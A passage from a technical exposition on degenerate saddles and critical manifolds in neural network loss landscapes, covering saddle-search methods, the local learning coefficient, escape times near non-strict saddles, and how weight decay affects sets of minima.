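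Luo and colleagues tested this on a network with one input, six tanh neurons and 18 parameters, trained on 15 examples from a two-neuron target. By splitting neurons, they constructed a five-dimensional manifold of saddles with five negative, five zero and eight positive eigenvalues. Splitting a single neuron at a minimum into six gives these counts, because the three original positive eigenvalues remain and each of the five added neurons contributes one negative, one zero and one positive eigenvalue. Starting from a random perturbation of a known saddle, the search converged at similar rates for every k from 5 to 10. With Nesterov's momentum method, the gradient norm fell to 10⁻¹⁵ in about 5,000 steps.

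The convergence rate depends on the ratio between the sizes of the largest and smallest nonzero Hessian eigenvalues, which can be very large. Yin, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Hybrid Newton–BFGS High-index Saddle Dynamics for Accelerating Saddle-point Searches*, therefore scale the steps by estimates of the curvature. Their test network has four hidden layers and 100 parameters, and its saddles come from a narrower network with 13 fewer neurons. As the embedding principle predicts, these saddles form a 13-dimensional manifold. The Hessian there has 31 negative, 13 zero and 56 positive eigenvalues, and the ratio is about 346,000. Within 2,000 steps, the new method came within about 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the manifold, closer than the older versions. The proof of faster convergence covers only non-degenerate saddles, so the evidence for manifolds is this experiment.

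*A Derivative-Free Saddle-Search Algorithm with Linear Convergence Rate* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient and Hessian with estimates from loss values alone. In a five-layer linear network, the method located a degenerate saddle with 16 negative eigenvalues. Convergence was again linear until the squared gradient levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁴. The network has 440 parameters, the most in any of these neural network tests. Each step requires k eigenvectors, and k can grow with the network, so the results don't show that the method could map the saddles of a large model.

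### Where critical manifolds cross

A third weight is enough to break the Morse–Bott condition. The loss of the three-weight network is L = (abc − 1)²/2, with the gradient

∇L = (abc − 1)(bc, ac, ab).

The gradient vanishes where abc = 1 and where bc, ac and ab are all zero, which happens exactly when at least two of the three weights are zero. The critical set is therefore the surface abc = 1 together with the three coordinate axes.

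On the surface, the error is zero and the Hessian is the product of the column vector (bc, ac, ab) and its transpose. It has one positive eigenvalue, b²c² + a²c² + a²b², and two zero eigenvalues. The surface is also two-dimensional, so its points form a non-degenerate manifold of minima.

At a point (0, 0, c) on an axis, the error is −1 and the Hessian is

```
H =  |  0   −c   0 |
     | −c    0   0 |
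     |  0    0   0 |
```

The Hessian has eigenvalues −c along (1, 1, 0), c along (1, −1, 0), and 0 along the axis. When c is nonzero, the index and the nullity are both 1, and the only flat direction is tangent to the axis, so the Morse–Bott condition holds. A saddle search with k = 1 or k = 2 then converges to the axis from nearby.

At c = 0 all three eigenvalues are zero. The three axes meet there, and no smooth curve or surface looks like three crossing lines, so the critical set is not a manifold at this point. The two directions also exchange roles. For positive c the loss falls along (1, 1, 0), and for negative c it falls along (1, −1, 0). Without the origin, the axes would be six separate half-lines, each a non-degenerate manifold of saddles. But the nonzero eigenvalues on each half-line shrink to zero towards the origin, and the guaranteed distance to the next critical point shrinks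 with them. (This weak curvature is also what slows training near the origin.)

### Global minima with extra flat directions

Crossings can also occur among global minima, but they are unusual when a smooth network has more parameters than target values. In that case, the zero-loss minima form a smooth manifold of dimension d − bn for almost every choice of targets. With squared loss, the Hessian's nullity at these minima is also d − bn, so they satisfy the Morse–Bott condition.

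Targets that a smaller network can produce are among the exceptions. Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, analyse a network with two inputs and two exponential neurons,

f(x) = a₁e^{w₁·x} + a₂e^{w₂·x},

which learns a target with a single neuron, āe^{w̄·x}. It has six parameters and can reproduce the target exactly in three ways:

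| How the network matches the target | Dimension | Nullity | Convergence nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons have input weights w̄, and a₁ + a₂ = ā | 1 | 3 | slower than linear |
| Neuron 1 equals the target neuron, and a₂ = 0 | 2 | 2 | linear |
| Neuron 2 equals the target neuron, and a₁ = 0 | 2 | 2 | linear |

The nullities and rates are typical values. They hold for the line in the top row when there are at least five examples, and for the two planes when there are at least four. The Morse–Bott condition fails everywhere on the line but holds almost everywhere on the planes, with exceptions such as the points where they meet the line.

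The two extra flat directions on the line come from splitting a neuron. Moving the two neurons' input weights in opposite directions, by a₂u and −a₁u, changes the output only to second order in u, as at the split critical points discussed earlier. This change contributed to the Hessian at those points because the error was not zero. Here the error is zero, so the loss contains only the square of the change and grows as the fourth power of u. Gradient flow converges slowly to such a minimum. For example, on the function x⁴, x shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so halving x takes four times the total time.

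With five examples, an arbitrarily small change to the targets restores the Morse–Bott condition. But the two new nonzero eigenvalues are tiny, so training still slows down in almost the same way and converges at a linear rate only once the loss is very small.

### Separating the degenerate directions

When the Morse–Bott condition fails, the splitting lemma of René Thom still gives a partial normal form. At any critical point p of a smooth loss, with index s and nullity m, there are coordinates in which

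L = L(p) − y₁² − … − y_s² + y_{s+1}² + … + y_{d−m}² + h(x₁, …, x_m).

The function h has zero value, gradient and Hessian at the origin, so it describes the local behavior that the Hessian does not determine. The result is the Morse lemma when m = 0, since there is then no h, and the Morse–Bott lemma when h is zero everywhere. For x² + y⁴, x² − y⁴ and x² + y³, h is y⁴, −y⁴ and y³ respectively.

To find h, hold the degenerate coordinates x fixed and solve for the y at which the gradient across them vanishes. The Hessian is invertible in those directions, so the implicit function theorem guarantees exactly one solution nearby. The loss at this solution, minus L(p), is h(x). It is not enough to set y to zero, as the following function of two variables shows:

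x² − 2xy² + ½y⁴ = (x − y²)² − ½y⁴.

At the origin, the function's Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the flat direction is the y-axis. The function equals ½y⁴ along that axis, so it rises away from the origin, as it initially does along every other straight line through the origin. But it equals −½y⁴ along the parabola x = y², so the origin is a saddle. The lemma gives h = −½y⁴, which correctly classifies the origin as a saddle.

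For the exponential network, the lemma reduces the problem from six variables to three. At the origin of the three-weight network, it does not reduce the number of variables, because every direction is degenerate and h equals the whole loss up to a constant. The problem also remains difficult in large networks, where h can have hundreds of thousands of variables. Such an h is simpler than the full loss, but there is no general method for determining its shape.

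### How much volume has low loss?

At a minimum, one can instead measure how flat the loss is without determining its exact shape. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near the minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, for small ε it behaves like

V(ε) ≈ cε^λ(log 1/ε)^(k−1),

where c is a constant, k is a whole number called the multiplicity, and λ is the local learning coefficient. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with degenerate minima. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so the minimum is highly degenerate.

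Near a non-degenerate minimum, the low-loss region is approximately an ellipsoid. Its width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. On a non-degenerate manifold of minima of dimension m, only the d − m directions across the manifold contribute, so λ = (d − m)/2. If the loss grows as the fourth power in some direction, the region's width in that direction is proportional to ε^(1/4), and the direction contributes ¼ to λ instead of ½.

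The loss (ab)² has its minima on the two axes, which cross at the origin. Within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the condition (ab)² < ε describes a cross-shaped region of area

4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε).

So λ is ½ at the origin, half its value of d/2 = 1 at a non-degenerate minimum with two parameters, and the multiplicity is 2. At ε = 0.0001, the area where the loss is below ε is about 0.224, about 700 times the area of 0.000314 for the non-degenerate loss a² + b².

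| Loss and minimum | Nullity | λ | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² at the origin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a² + b⁴ at the origin | 1 | ¾ | 1 |
| (ab − 1)²/2 at any point of the curve | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| (ab)² at the origin | 2 | ½ | 2 |

The nullity alone does not determine λ, as the two middle rows show, and λ does not determine how fast training converges. In the exponential network with at least five examples, λ = 2 at typical points on both the line and the planes, but only the planes have linear convergence. A typical point on the line has three ordinary directions and two in which the loss grows as the fourth power, so λ = 3/2 + 2/4 = 2. A typical point on one of the planes has four ordinary directions, so λ = 4/2 = 2.

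The coefficient λ does not depend on the choice of coordinates, unlike the Hessian's eigenvalues. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) credits the proof to Lau and colleagues, who defined the local version of the coefficient. On the curve ab = 1, the sharpness has a minimum of 2 and no upper limit, but λ is ½ everywhere. This fits the network's function, which depends on only one number, the product ab.

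### Estimating the coefficient in trained networks

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so researchers sample parameter settings near the trained ones. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the estimate used for transformers:

λ̂ = nβ(average loss of the samples − loss at w*),

where w* denotes the trained parameters, n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The samples w come from a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²), in which γ keeps them close to w*.

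For a quadratic loss with Hessian eigenvalues h₁, …, h_d, the estimate works out to

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ).

Each large eigenvalue contributes about ½ and each zero eigenvalue contributes nothing, as the theory requires. But the dividing line between large and small eigenvalues depends on γ. If nβ = 10,000 and γ = 100, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.495, one of 0.01 contributes 0.25 and one of 0.0001 contributes 0.005. In a spectrum without a gap, like the one Meterez and colleagues measured, many eigenvalues can lie near this line, and the estimate then depends on the sampler's settings. If training has stopped at a point that is not a minimum, negative eigenvalues can also make the estimate too low.

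The sampling methods can be checked on linear networks, where exact values are available. *From Global to Local* uses a formula due to Miki Aoyagi for specially constructed parameters, at which the coefficient is as small as possible. That formula does not apply to generic parameters, which need a separate calculation that becomes the bottleneck as the networks grow.

Researchers have since applied the estimator to much larger models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites work on Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and a 9-billion-parameter reward model. It also notes that this work had no reference for how far the samples may move from the trained parameters, and that nobody had separated the estimate from the Fisher information, an older measure of how sensitive a model is to its parameters. Estimates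 at this scale are therefore better suited to comparing models or stages of training under the same sampler settings than to counting degenerate directions.

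## What happens to training near a degenerate saddle?

Gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a saddle whose Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, even if other eigenvalues are zero. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, gradient descent can converge to the saddle or spend a very long time near it.

A saddle is strict if its Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, and non-strict otherwise. Every non-degenerate saddle is strict, but a degenerate one can be either. In the three-weight network with loss (abc − 1)²/2, the saddles (0, 0, c) with c ≠ 0 are degenerate but strict, while the origin, where the Hessian is zero, is non-strict.

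### Why gradient descent avoids strict saddles

Near a saddle, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement along each Hessian eigenvector by about 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is negative, this factor is greater than 1 and the displacement grows. On an exactly quadratic loss, gradient descent can therefore converge to the saddle only if it starts with no displacement along the eigenvectors with negative λ. For a saddle of index s, such starting points form a flat set of dimension at most d − s, which has zero volume in the d-dimensional parameter space.

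*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee et al., 2016) extends this argument to general losses. By the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems, all runs that stay near a strict saddle forever lie on a possibly curved surface, again of dimension at most d − s. A run that starts far away and converges to the saddle must enter this surface after finitely many steps, so tracing the surface back through one step, two steps and so on finds all such starts. If η is smaller than the inverse of the largest curvature, the derivative of a step, I − ηH, is invertible, so tracing back never turns a set of zero volume into one of positive volume. The starts that lead to the saddle therefore form a countable union of zero-volume sets, which has zero volume.

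This is enough for isolated saddles, but it does not immediately extend to curves of them, because uncountably many sets of zero volume can fill a space. For example, each minimum of x² in the plane attracts only a horizontal line, but together these lines cover the plane. Panageas and Piliouras extended the result to non-isolated saddles in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016). The surface near one strict saddle also contains the runs that converge to neighbouring saddles, and countably many neighbourhoods are enough to cover any set of saddles. Almost no start therefore converges to any of the points (0, 0, c) in the three-weight network, although these points form half-lines.

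*First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the result beyond plain gradient descent to block coordinate descent, mirror descent and several other methods. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) covers a method that updates one randomly chosen parameter at a time, but it assumes that every strict saddle is non-degenerate, which rules out points like (0, 0, c).

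Some condition on the step size is necessary to guarantee that gradient descent avoids strict saddles. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) studies a method that tries a fixed initial step size and shrinks it until the loss falls enough. The method avoids strict saddles for almost every starting point and almost every initial step size. The result cannot cover every initial step size, because on one function with a strict saddle at the origin, an initial step size of 1 takes every starting point more than 2 away from the origin straight to the saddle.

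If every critical point other than the global minima is a strict saddle, showing that training avoids saddles can be enough to prove that it succeeds. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) uses this argument for two ReLU neurons that learn to imitate two target neurons. It proves that gradient flow converges from almost every starting point to the target weights, possibly with the two neurons swapped. Because the loss is not smooth where a neuron's weights are all zero, the proof must also show that training stays away from those points.

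### Avoiding a saddle can still take a long time

The avoidance theorems cover where training ends but not how long it takes to get there. Suppose a run starts at distance δ from the surface that leads into the saddle. Under gradient flow, its displacement along a downhill direction with eigenvalue λ grows like e^(|λ|t), so it reaches distance 1 after time log(1/δ)/|λ|. For δ = 10⁻⁶, this time is about 13.8 when λ = −1 and about 13,800 when λ = −0.001.

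A series of saddles can be much worse. Suppose training leaves each saddle at rate 1 while its displacement along the next saddle's downhill direction shrinks at rate 2. If leaving the first saddle takes time T, that displacement shrinks by a factor of e^(2T), so leaving the second takes about 2T. The delay doubles each time, so the twenty-first saddle takes about a million times as long as the first. Simon Du, Chi Jin and colleagues proved in 2017 that gradient descent can take exponential time in this way. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that this happens even with fairly natural random starts and functions that are not pathological.

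Small random pushes keep gradient descent from getting stuck at strict saddles. *Understanding the Implicit Regularization of Gradient Descent in Over-parameterized Models* (2025) compares two runs whose starting points differ slightly along the most downhill direction. The gap between them grows exponentially, so at least one soon leaves the saddle and lowers the loss. The starting points that stay stuck therefore fill only a thin slab, and a random push is unlikely to land in it. The argument requires the Hessian to have an eigenvalue below −√(ρε), where ε bounds the gradient and ρ limits how fast the Hessian changes.

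### Saddles that attract training

Without a negative eigenvalue, a saddle can attract a large set of starts. The simplest example is x³. Gradient flow obeys dx/dt = −3x², and from a positive start x₀ its solution is

x(t) = x₀/(1 + 3x₀t).

Every run that starts at a positive value therefore converges to the origin, although the loss is lower just to the left of it. Convergence is also slow. A run that starts at 1 takes time 33 to reach 0.01 and 333 to reach 0.001. Cooper gives the two-dimensional example x³ + y³, where a whole quadrant of starting points converges to the origin.

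Other non-strict saddles attract almost no starts. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, found a test that recognises many of them. Let P be the lowest-order part of the loss at the saddle, apart from the constant, and let k be its degree. Write the displacement as a length r times a direction ω, and let p(ω) be the value of P in that direction. To leading order, gradient flow then becomes

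dr/dt = −k r^(k−1) p(ω) and dω/dt = −r^(k−2) ∇p(ω),

where the gradient of p is taken on the sphere of directions. The direction itself thus moves downhill on p, while the length shrinks if p is positive and grows if p is negative. A run can reach the saddle only if its direction settles where p is zero or positive. If every critical point of p with p ≥ 0 has a downhill direction on the sphere, and the critical points of p are isolated, almost no run does so.

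For the monkey saddle x³ − 3xy², p is cos 3φ, where φ is the angle. The only critical points of p with p ≥ 0 are its three maxima, so almost every start avoids the saddle. For x³ + y³, p has a local minimum of about 0.71 at 45 degrees. Starts in the positive quadrant turn toward that direction, and their distance from the saddle shrinks to zero.

The test is sufficient but not necessary. The function x² − y⁴ fails it because p = cos² φ has minima with value zero, even though only starting points with y = 0 converge to the saddle.

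### The three-weight network

The origin of the three-weight network passes the test. The lowest-order part of the loss is −abc, which has fourteen critical points on the sphere. Four are minima, where −abc is negative. The other ten are maxima or saddles, so each has a downhill direction.

Some starts nevertheless flow into the origin. If a = b = c = w, gradient flow reduces to

dw/dt = (1 − w³)w².

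For negative w the right-hand side is positive, so w rises towards zero and stops there. Near zero, the equation is approximately dw/dt = w². Starting from −0.1, w therefore takes about 90 units of time to reach −0.01.

Starts that reach the origin are exceptional because they must lie on the four lines in three-dimensional space where |a| = |b| = |c|. Each weight changes at the rate (1 − abc) times the product of the other two, so a², b² and c² all change at the same rate, 2abc(1 − abc). The differences a² − b² and b² − c² are therefore conserved. Both are zero at the origin, so they must also be zero at any start that reaches it.

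If training starts slightly off such a line, at (−0.1, −0.11, −0.12), all three weights first move towards zero. At a time of about 19, a crosses zero while b and c are still negative, at about −0.046 and −0.066. The product abc becomes positive, the weights grow in magnitude, and a reaches 0.5 at a time of about 45. With the signs of all three starting weights made positive, a reaches 0.5 at a time of about 7. Unequal weights therefore prevent training from converging to the origin, but it can still spend a long time nearby.

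### Can higher derivatives identify a saddle?

When the Hessian is inconclusive, one can look at higher derivatives, but this soon becomes computationally hard. In *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*, Anandkumar and Ge (2016) call a point x a p-th order local minimum if no nearby point y has a loss lower by more than a constant times |y − x|^(p+1). A second-order local minimum is a critical point with no negative Hessian eigenvalue. A third-order local minimum must also have zero third derivative along every direction in the kernel of the Hessian.

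A computer can check the third-order condition in polynomial time by finding the kernel of the Hessian and testing whether the third derivatives vanish on it. The monkey saddle fails this test, which correctly rules out a minimum. But the function y² + x²y passes at the origin even though the origin is a saddle, because the function equals −¼x⁴ along the parabola y = −½x². Deeper networks also need higher-order tests. The loss (abc − 1)²/2 fails the third-order test at the origin, but with a fourth weight the lowest-order non-constant term is −abcd, so the origin passes despite being a saddle.

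Anandkumar and Ge give an algorithm that always converges to a third-order local minimum. It alternates second-order steps with steps in a subspace where the third derivatives are large compared with the Hessian. It cannot use the Hessian's kernel as this subspace, because the Hessian may be positive definite at every point leading up to a degenerate saddle.

They also prove that finding a fourth-order local minimum is NP-hard, even for well-behaved functions. When the first three derivatives vanish, one has to decide whether a degree-four polynomial is ever negative, and no efficient method can do this in all cases unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that any particular network's saddles are hard to classify. Even the third-order test is impractical for large networks, since a loss function with a million parameters has 10¹⁸ third derivatives.

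### Which saddles of linear networks are strict?

Linear networks are the only large family with a complete classification of critical points. Kenji Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that, with squared loss and under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a linear network is global and every other critical point is a saddle. All saddles are strict in networks with one hidden layer, but deeper networks also have non-strict saddles, such as the point where all weights are zero.

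*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2022) determines exactly which saddles of these networks are non-strict. It considers a network with weight matrices W₁, …, W_H, where W₁ is closest to the input, and assumes at least as many examples as inputs, at least as many inputs as outputs, and data without exact coincidences. The best linear fit to the data then splits into components, and learning component i lowers the sum of squared errors by λᵢ, with λ₁ > λ₂ > … .

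At every critical point, the product W_H…W₁ has learned a subset of these components exactly and none of the others. The number of learned components is the product's rank r, which cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer. If the learned components are not the r largest, the point is a strict saddle. If they are the r largest, the point is a global minimum when r equals the narrowest width, and a saddle that can be strict or non-strict when r is smaller.

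For example, suppose every layer has width 2, the data fit a linear map exactly, and the two components are worth 4 and 1:

| Components learned | Loss | Type of critical point |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | strict or non-strict saddle |
| the smaller | 4 | strict saddle |
| the larger | 1 | strict or non-strict saddle |
| both | 0 | global minimum |

Non-strict saddles in this network therefore occur at only two values of the loss, 5 and 1, and only if H is at least 3.

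In the undecided rows, the type depends on the ranks of partial products. Choose two layers i > j and remove them. This leaves the product of the layers between them,

W_{i−1}…W_{j+1},

and the product that goes round the other way through the data,

W_{j−1}…W₁ Σ_XY W_H…W_{i+1},

where Σ_XY is the correlation matrix between inputs and desired outputs. An empty product counts as the identity. Neither rank can be less than r. The saddle is non-strict exactly when, for every pair of layers, at least one of the two ranks equals r.

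The condition concerns whether the network can learn another component by changing only two layers, since a second-order change to the loss involves two layers at a time. If both remaining products have room for another component, changing the two layers can lower the loss, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. If one of the products already has rank r, changing that pair cannot lower the loss in this way. When this is true of every pair, at least three layers must change together, and the descent appears only in higher derivatives.

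The condition agrees with the three-weight network, where r = 0 at every saddle. At (0, 0, c), removing the two zero weights leaves an empty product and a nonzero one, so the saddle is strict. At the origin, removing any two weights still leaves a zero weight, so the saddle is non-strict. With two weight matrices, the two products are the identity and Σ_XY. Both have enough rank, so the condition recovers Kawaguchi's result for one hidden layer. In deeper networks, three weight matrices of rank r are enough to make the saddle non-strict.

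Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz trained linear networks with five weight layers on random data, using Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. They started each run near a saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. The loss soon fell near strict saddles but often stayed level for many epochs near non-strict ones. Someone watching only the loss could mistake such a plateau for a minimum.

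It is not fully known whether random starts can converge to these saddles. The avoidance test applies only partly to wide linear networks. If the inputs and targets are correlated, every critical direction at the origin with p ≥ 0 has a downhill direction, as the test requires. The test also requires the critical points of p to be isolated, but they form continuous families because rotating a hidden layer leaves p unchanged. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg conjecture that almost every start avoids such saddles anyway.

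### Non-strict saddles in nonlinear networks

Nonlinear networks have similar points. Cooper considers networks with biases and a smooth activation function that is zero at zero, such as tanh. In the star locus, the output layer's weight matrix and at least one earlier weight matrix are zero, along with the hidden biases from the earliest zero matrix onwards. The output layer then receives zero, so the network returns its output bias for every input. In a subset called the core locus, at least two earlier weight matrices are zero.

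These points are critical only if the errors add up to zero, so the output bias must be the mean of the targets. Cooper's formula gives the sum of the targets instead, although the proof uses the correct condition. With targets 1 and 3, an output bias of 2 gives errors of 1 and −1, and the gradient is zero. An output bias of 4, the sum of the targets, gives errors of 3 and 1, and the derivative of the sum of squared errors with respect to the bias is 8.

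At a star point outside the core, two zero matrices block the signal. Changing both at once usually lets through a signal correlated with the errors, so these points are typically strict saddles, like (0, 0, c). In the core locus, at least three matrices must change together for any signal to pass, and all the corresponding second derivatives vanish.

In the core locus, the Hessian is diagonal, and its only nonzero entries are the second derivatives with respect to the output biases, each equal to 2n for n examples. The Hessian therefore has one positive eigenvalue for each output, so a ten-output network trained on 1,000 examples has ten eigenvalues of 2,000. Cooper states that there is exactly one positive eigenvalue, which is true only for a network with one output. The important part of the result is unaffected, since no eigenvalue is negative.

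These sets can be large. A network with 10 inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 31,501 parameters. Setting its last three weight matrices to zero, with the biases as required, leaves all 11,200 parameters of the first two layers free. At each of these points, 31,500 of the 31,501 Hessian eigenvalues are zero, whether or not the network has more parameters than data points.

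Cooper knew of no proof that the starting points from which training converges to the core locus have zero volume. The test based on p, the lowest-order part of the loss, does not help, because here p depends only on the output biases. It is never negative and is zero in every direction that leaves those biases unchanged, so its minimum value is zero, as it is for x², the lowest-order part of x² − y⁴.

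### How long does escape take?

The number of small layers determines how long training stays near the origin. Suppose a linear network has one unit per layer and r of its weights start at the same small value ε, while the rest are of ordinary size and barely move at first. Each small weight w then grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other small weights:

dw/dt ≈ G w^(r−1).

The constant G combines the larger weights with the correlation between input and target. Solving the equation gives the time needed to reach a fixed size c:

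| r | Time to grow from ε to c |
|---|---|
| 1 | (c − ε)/G |
| 2 | log(c/ε)/G |
| 3 or more | (ε^(−(r−2)) − c^(−(r−2)))/((r − 2)G) |

With r = 2 the saddle is strict, and the time depends only logarithmically on ε. With r = 3 or more, the Hessian vanishes in the small weights and the time grows as a power of 1/ε. For G = 1 and c = 0.5, the times are

| r | From ε = 0.01 | From ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
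| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | 4,998 | 499,998 |

At ε = 0.01, escape takes 25 times as long with three small layers (r = 3) as with two (r = 2). Starting ten times closer to the saddle adds only 2.3 to the escape time for r = 2, but multiplies it by about ten for r = 3.

This also explains why the loss of a network with small initial weights often falls in steps. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved, a component of the data twice as strong escapes in half the time. In the two-component example, the loss would stay near 5, drop to about 1 as the network learns the larger component, level off, and then drop to 0. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle training. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, contrast it with starts far from the origin, from which linear networks learn all components at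 once and converge faster.

### Escape in deep nonlinear networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same law holds for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, GELU and SiLU. If the first r layers start at scale ε and the rest at scale one, the escape time is proportional to 1/Γ for r = 1, log(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2 and ε^(−(r−2))/Γ for larger r. Γ is the length of the average of yx over the data, where x is the input and y the target. The total depth, width and activation function affect only the constant in front.

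The proof replaces the exact conservation of a² − b² with an approximate version. In a linear or ReLU network without biases, the difference between the squared sizes of adjacent layers stays constant under gradient flow. With another activation function σ, this difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the signal entering a neuron. For tanh, this expression is about −⅔z³, which is very small near the saddle. The small layers therefore grow together, and a single equation like the one above describes them until they escape the saddle.

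The theorem covers gradient flow with squared loss and one output, and two of its conditions matter in practice. First, Γ must not be zero, so the target must have some linear correlation with the inputs. If the inputs are symmetric around zero and the target is x², Γ is zero and the theorem gives no escape time. Second, the network's initial output must already have a positive correlation with the linear part of the target. Flipping the sign of the last layer reverses that correlation at leading order, so about half of all symmetric random starts fail this condition. Training can then take longer, as in the three-weight network, where the start with negative signs took about 45 instead of 7.

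Experiments support the law where its conditions hold. For each r from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant at the smallest ε and used it to predict the escape times at the other scales closely. With r = 4, the fitted constant varied by less than 10% for each of the three activation functions, while the escape time changed about 35-fold. The predictions also held for inputs from the standard image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both constructed targets and class labels.

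The theorem describes only the first escape. With one output, all the features of the target that correlate linearly with the inputs start growing at the same time, so the stepwise learning seen in linear networks with several outputs does not appear at this stage. What happens to the remaining nonlinear features afterwards is an open question.

ReLU networks need a different method, because their loss has no Hessian at the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, use the fact that multiplying all the weights of an L-layer network without biases by c multiplies its output by c^L. Near the origin, the changing part of the loss is therefore approximately a function L₀ with the same property. An escape direction is a direction ρ in which the gradient of L₀ points straight back, ∇L₀(ρ) = −sρ, with a positive speed s. It takes the place of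 a downhill eigenvector. If the parameters are cρ, then

dc/dt = s c^(L−1),

which is the earlier equation with r = L. A small ReLU network with three or more layers thus has the same power-law delay.

Bantzis and colleagues also prove that in the fastest escape direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the second-largest singular value is at most of order ℓ^(−1/4) times the largest, so the bound only halves between layer 1 and layer 16. The early layers can have higher rank, and in one small example the first layer has rank two. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that deep ReLU networks then pass through a series of saddles of increasing complexity, but their proofs cover only the first saddle. Gradient flow may also settle on an escape direction that is not the fastest.

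### When is the delay irrelevant?

Ordinary initialisation avoids most of this delay in wide networks. The standard Xavier and He schemes choose the variance of the weights so that each layer roughly preserves the size of the signal. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, each weight is typically about 0.03 in magnitude, but the 1,000 weighted inputs add up to a signal about as large as a single input. No layer is small in the sense of the escape law, so the network does not start close to the origin. Rawal and DeWeese have to multiply the first r weight matrices by ε to produce the delay.

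Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz reinterpret an earlier convergence theorem to prove that, in wide enough linear networks, gradient descent from a Xavier initialization encounters no non-strict saddles. Width is essential, because Ohad Shamir proved that in a linear network with one unit per layer, gradient descent from standard initializations can take time exponential in the depth. With 50 layers, the output of such a network is the input times a product of 50 random numbers. If these are standard Gaussian, the product is typically about 10⁻¹⁴ in size, so the gradients are tiny even if no single weight is.

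The effect of noise depends on its source. Random noise added to the weights makes escape from strict saddles fast, and it can also help at non-strict saddles by moving the weights away from the origin. If it raises the typical weight from 0.01 to 0.1 and leaves the signs favourable, the remaining escape time for r = 3 falls from 98 to 8. But the known guarantees of fast escape assume a negative eigenvalue, which non-strict saddles lack.

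The noise from training on small batches is less useful for escaping the saddle when the weights are near the origin. In the three-weight network, each example's gradient is a multiple of (bc, ac, ab), so when all the weights are about 0.01, the gradient and its noise are both of order 0.0001. At the origin, the noise is zero. This fits the experiments of Rawal and DeWeese, in which the predicted delays persisted under stochastic gradient descent.

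## Can regularisation make critical points isolated?

Regularisation adds a penalty on the parameters to the training loss, usually to keep the weights small. The most common penalty, weight decay, is the sum of the squared parameters multiplied by a single coefficient. A penalty can break up a continuous set of critical points, because parameter settings with the same training loss can have different penalties. Bottman and colleagues proved that if every parameter has its own coefficient, the regularised loss of a network with smooth activations is a Morse function for almost every choice of coefficients. But ordinary weight decay leaves continuous sets of minima in wide linear networks and in ReLU networks with spare neurons.

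### Two neurons with a penalty

Take a linear network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and train it on the input 1 with desired output 1. Neuron i has incoming weight aᵢ and outgoing weight bᵢ. Without a penalty, the minima fill a three-dimensional surface, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1, in the four-dimensional parameter space. With a coefficient cᵢ for each neuron, the loss is

L = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)²/2 + ½c₁(a₁² + b₁²) + ½c₂(a₂² + b₂²).

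Let e be the error, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1. At a critical point, each neuron satisfies

ebᵢ + cᵢaᵢ = 0 and eaᵢ + cᵢbᵢ = 0.

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

(e + cᵢ)(aᵢ + bᵢ) = 0 and (e − cᵢ)(aᵢ − bᵢ) = 0.

If aᵢ and bᵢ differed for some neuron, e would equal cᵢ and be positive. The first equation would then give bⱼ = −aⱼ for both neurons, so e would be at most −1, which contradicts e being positive. So aᵢ = bᵢ for both neurons, and each neuron either has zero weights or satisfies e = −cᵢ.

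If both coefficients are 0.1, both neurons can satisfy e = −0.1 at once. The minima then form the circle a₁² + a₂² = 0.9, with loss 0.095. The Hessian eigenvalues there are 1.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the circle. Weight decay thus reduces the set of minima from three dimensions to one.

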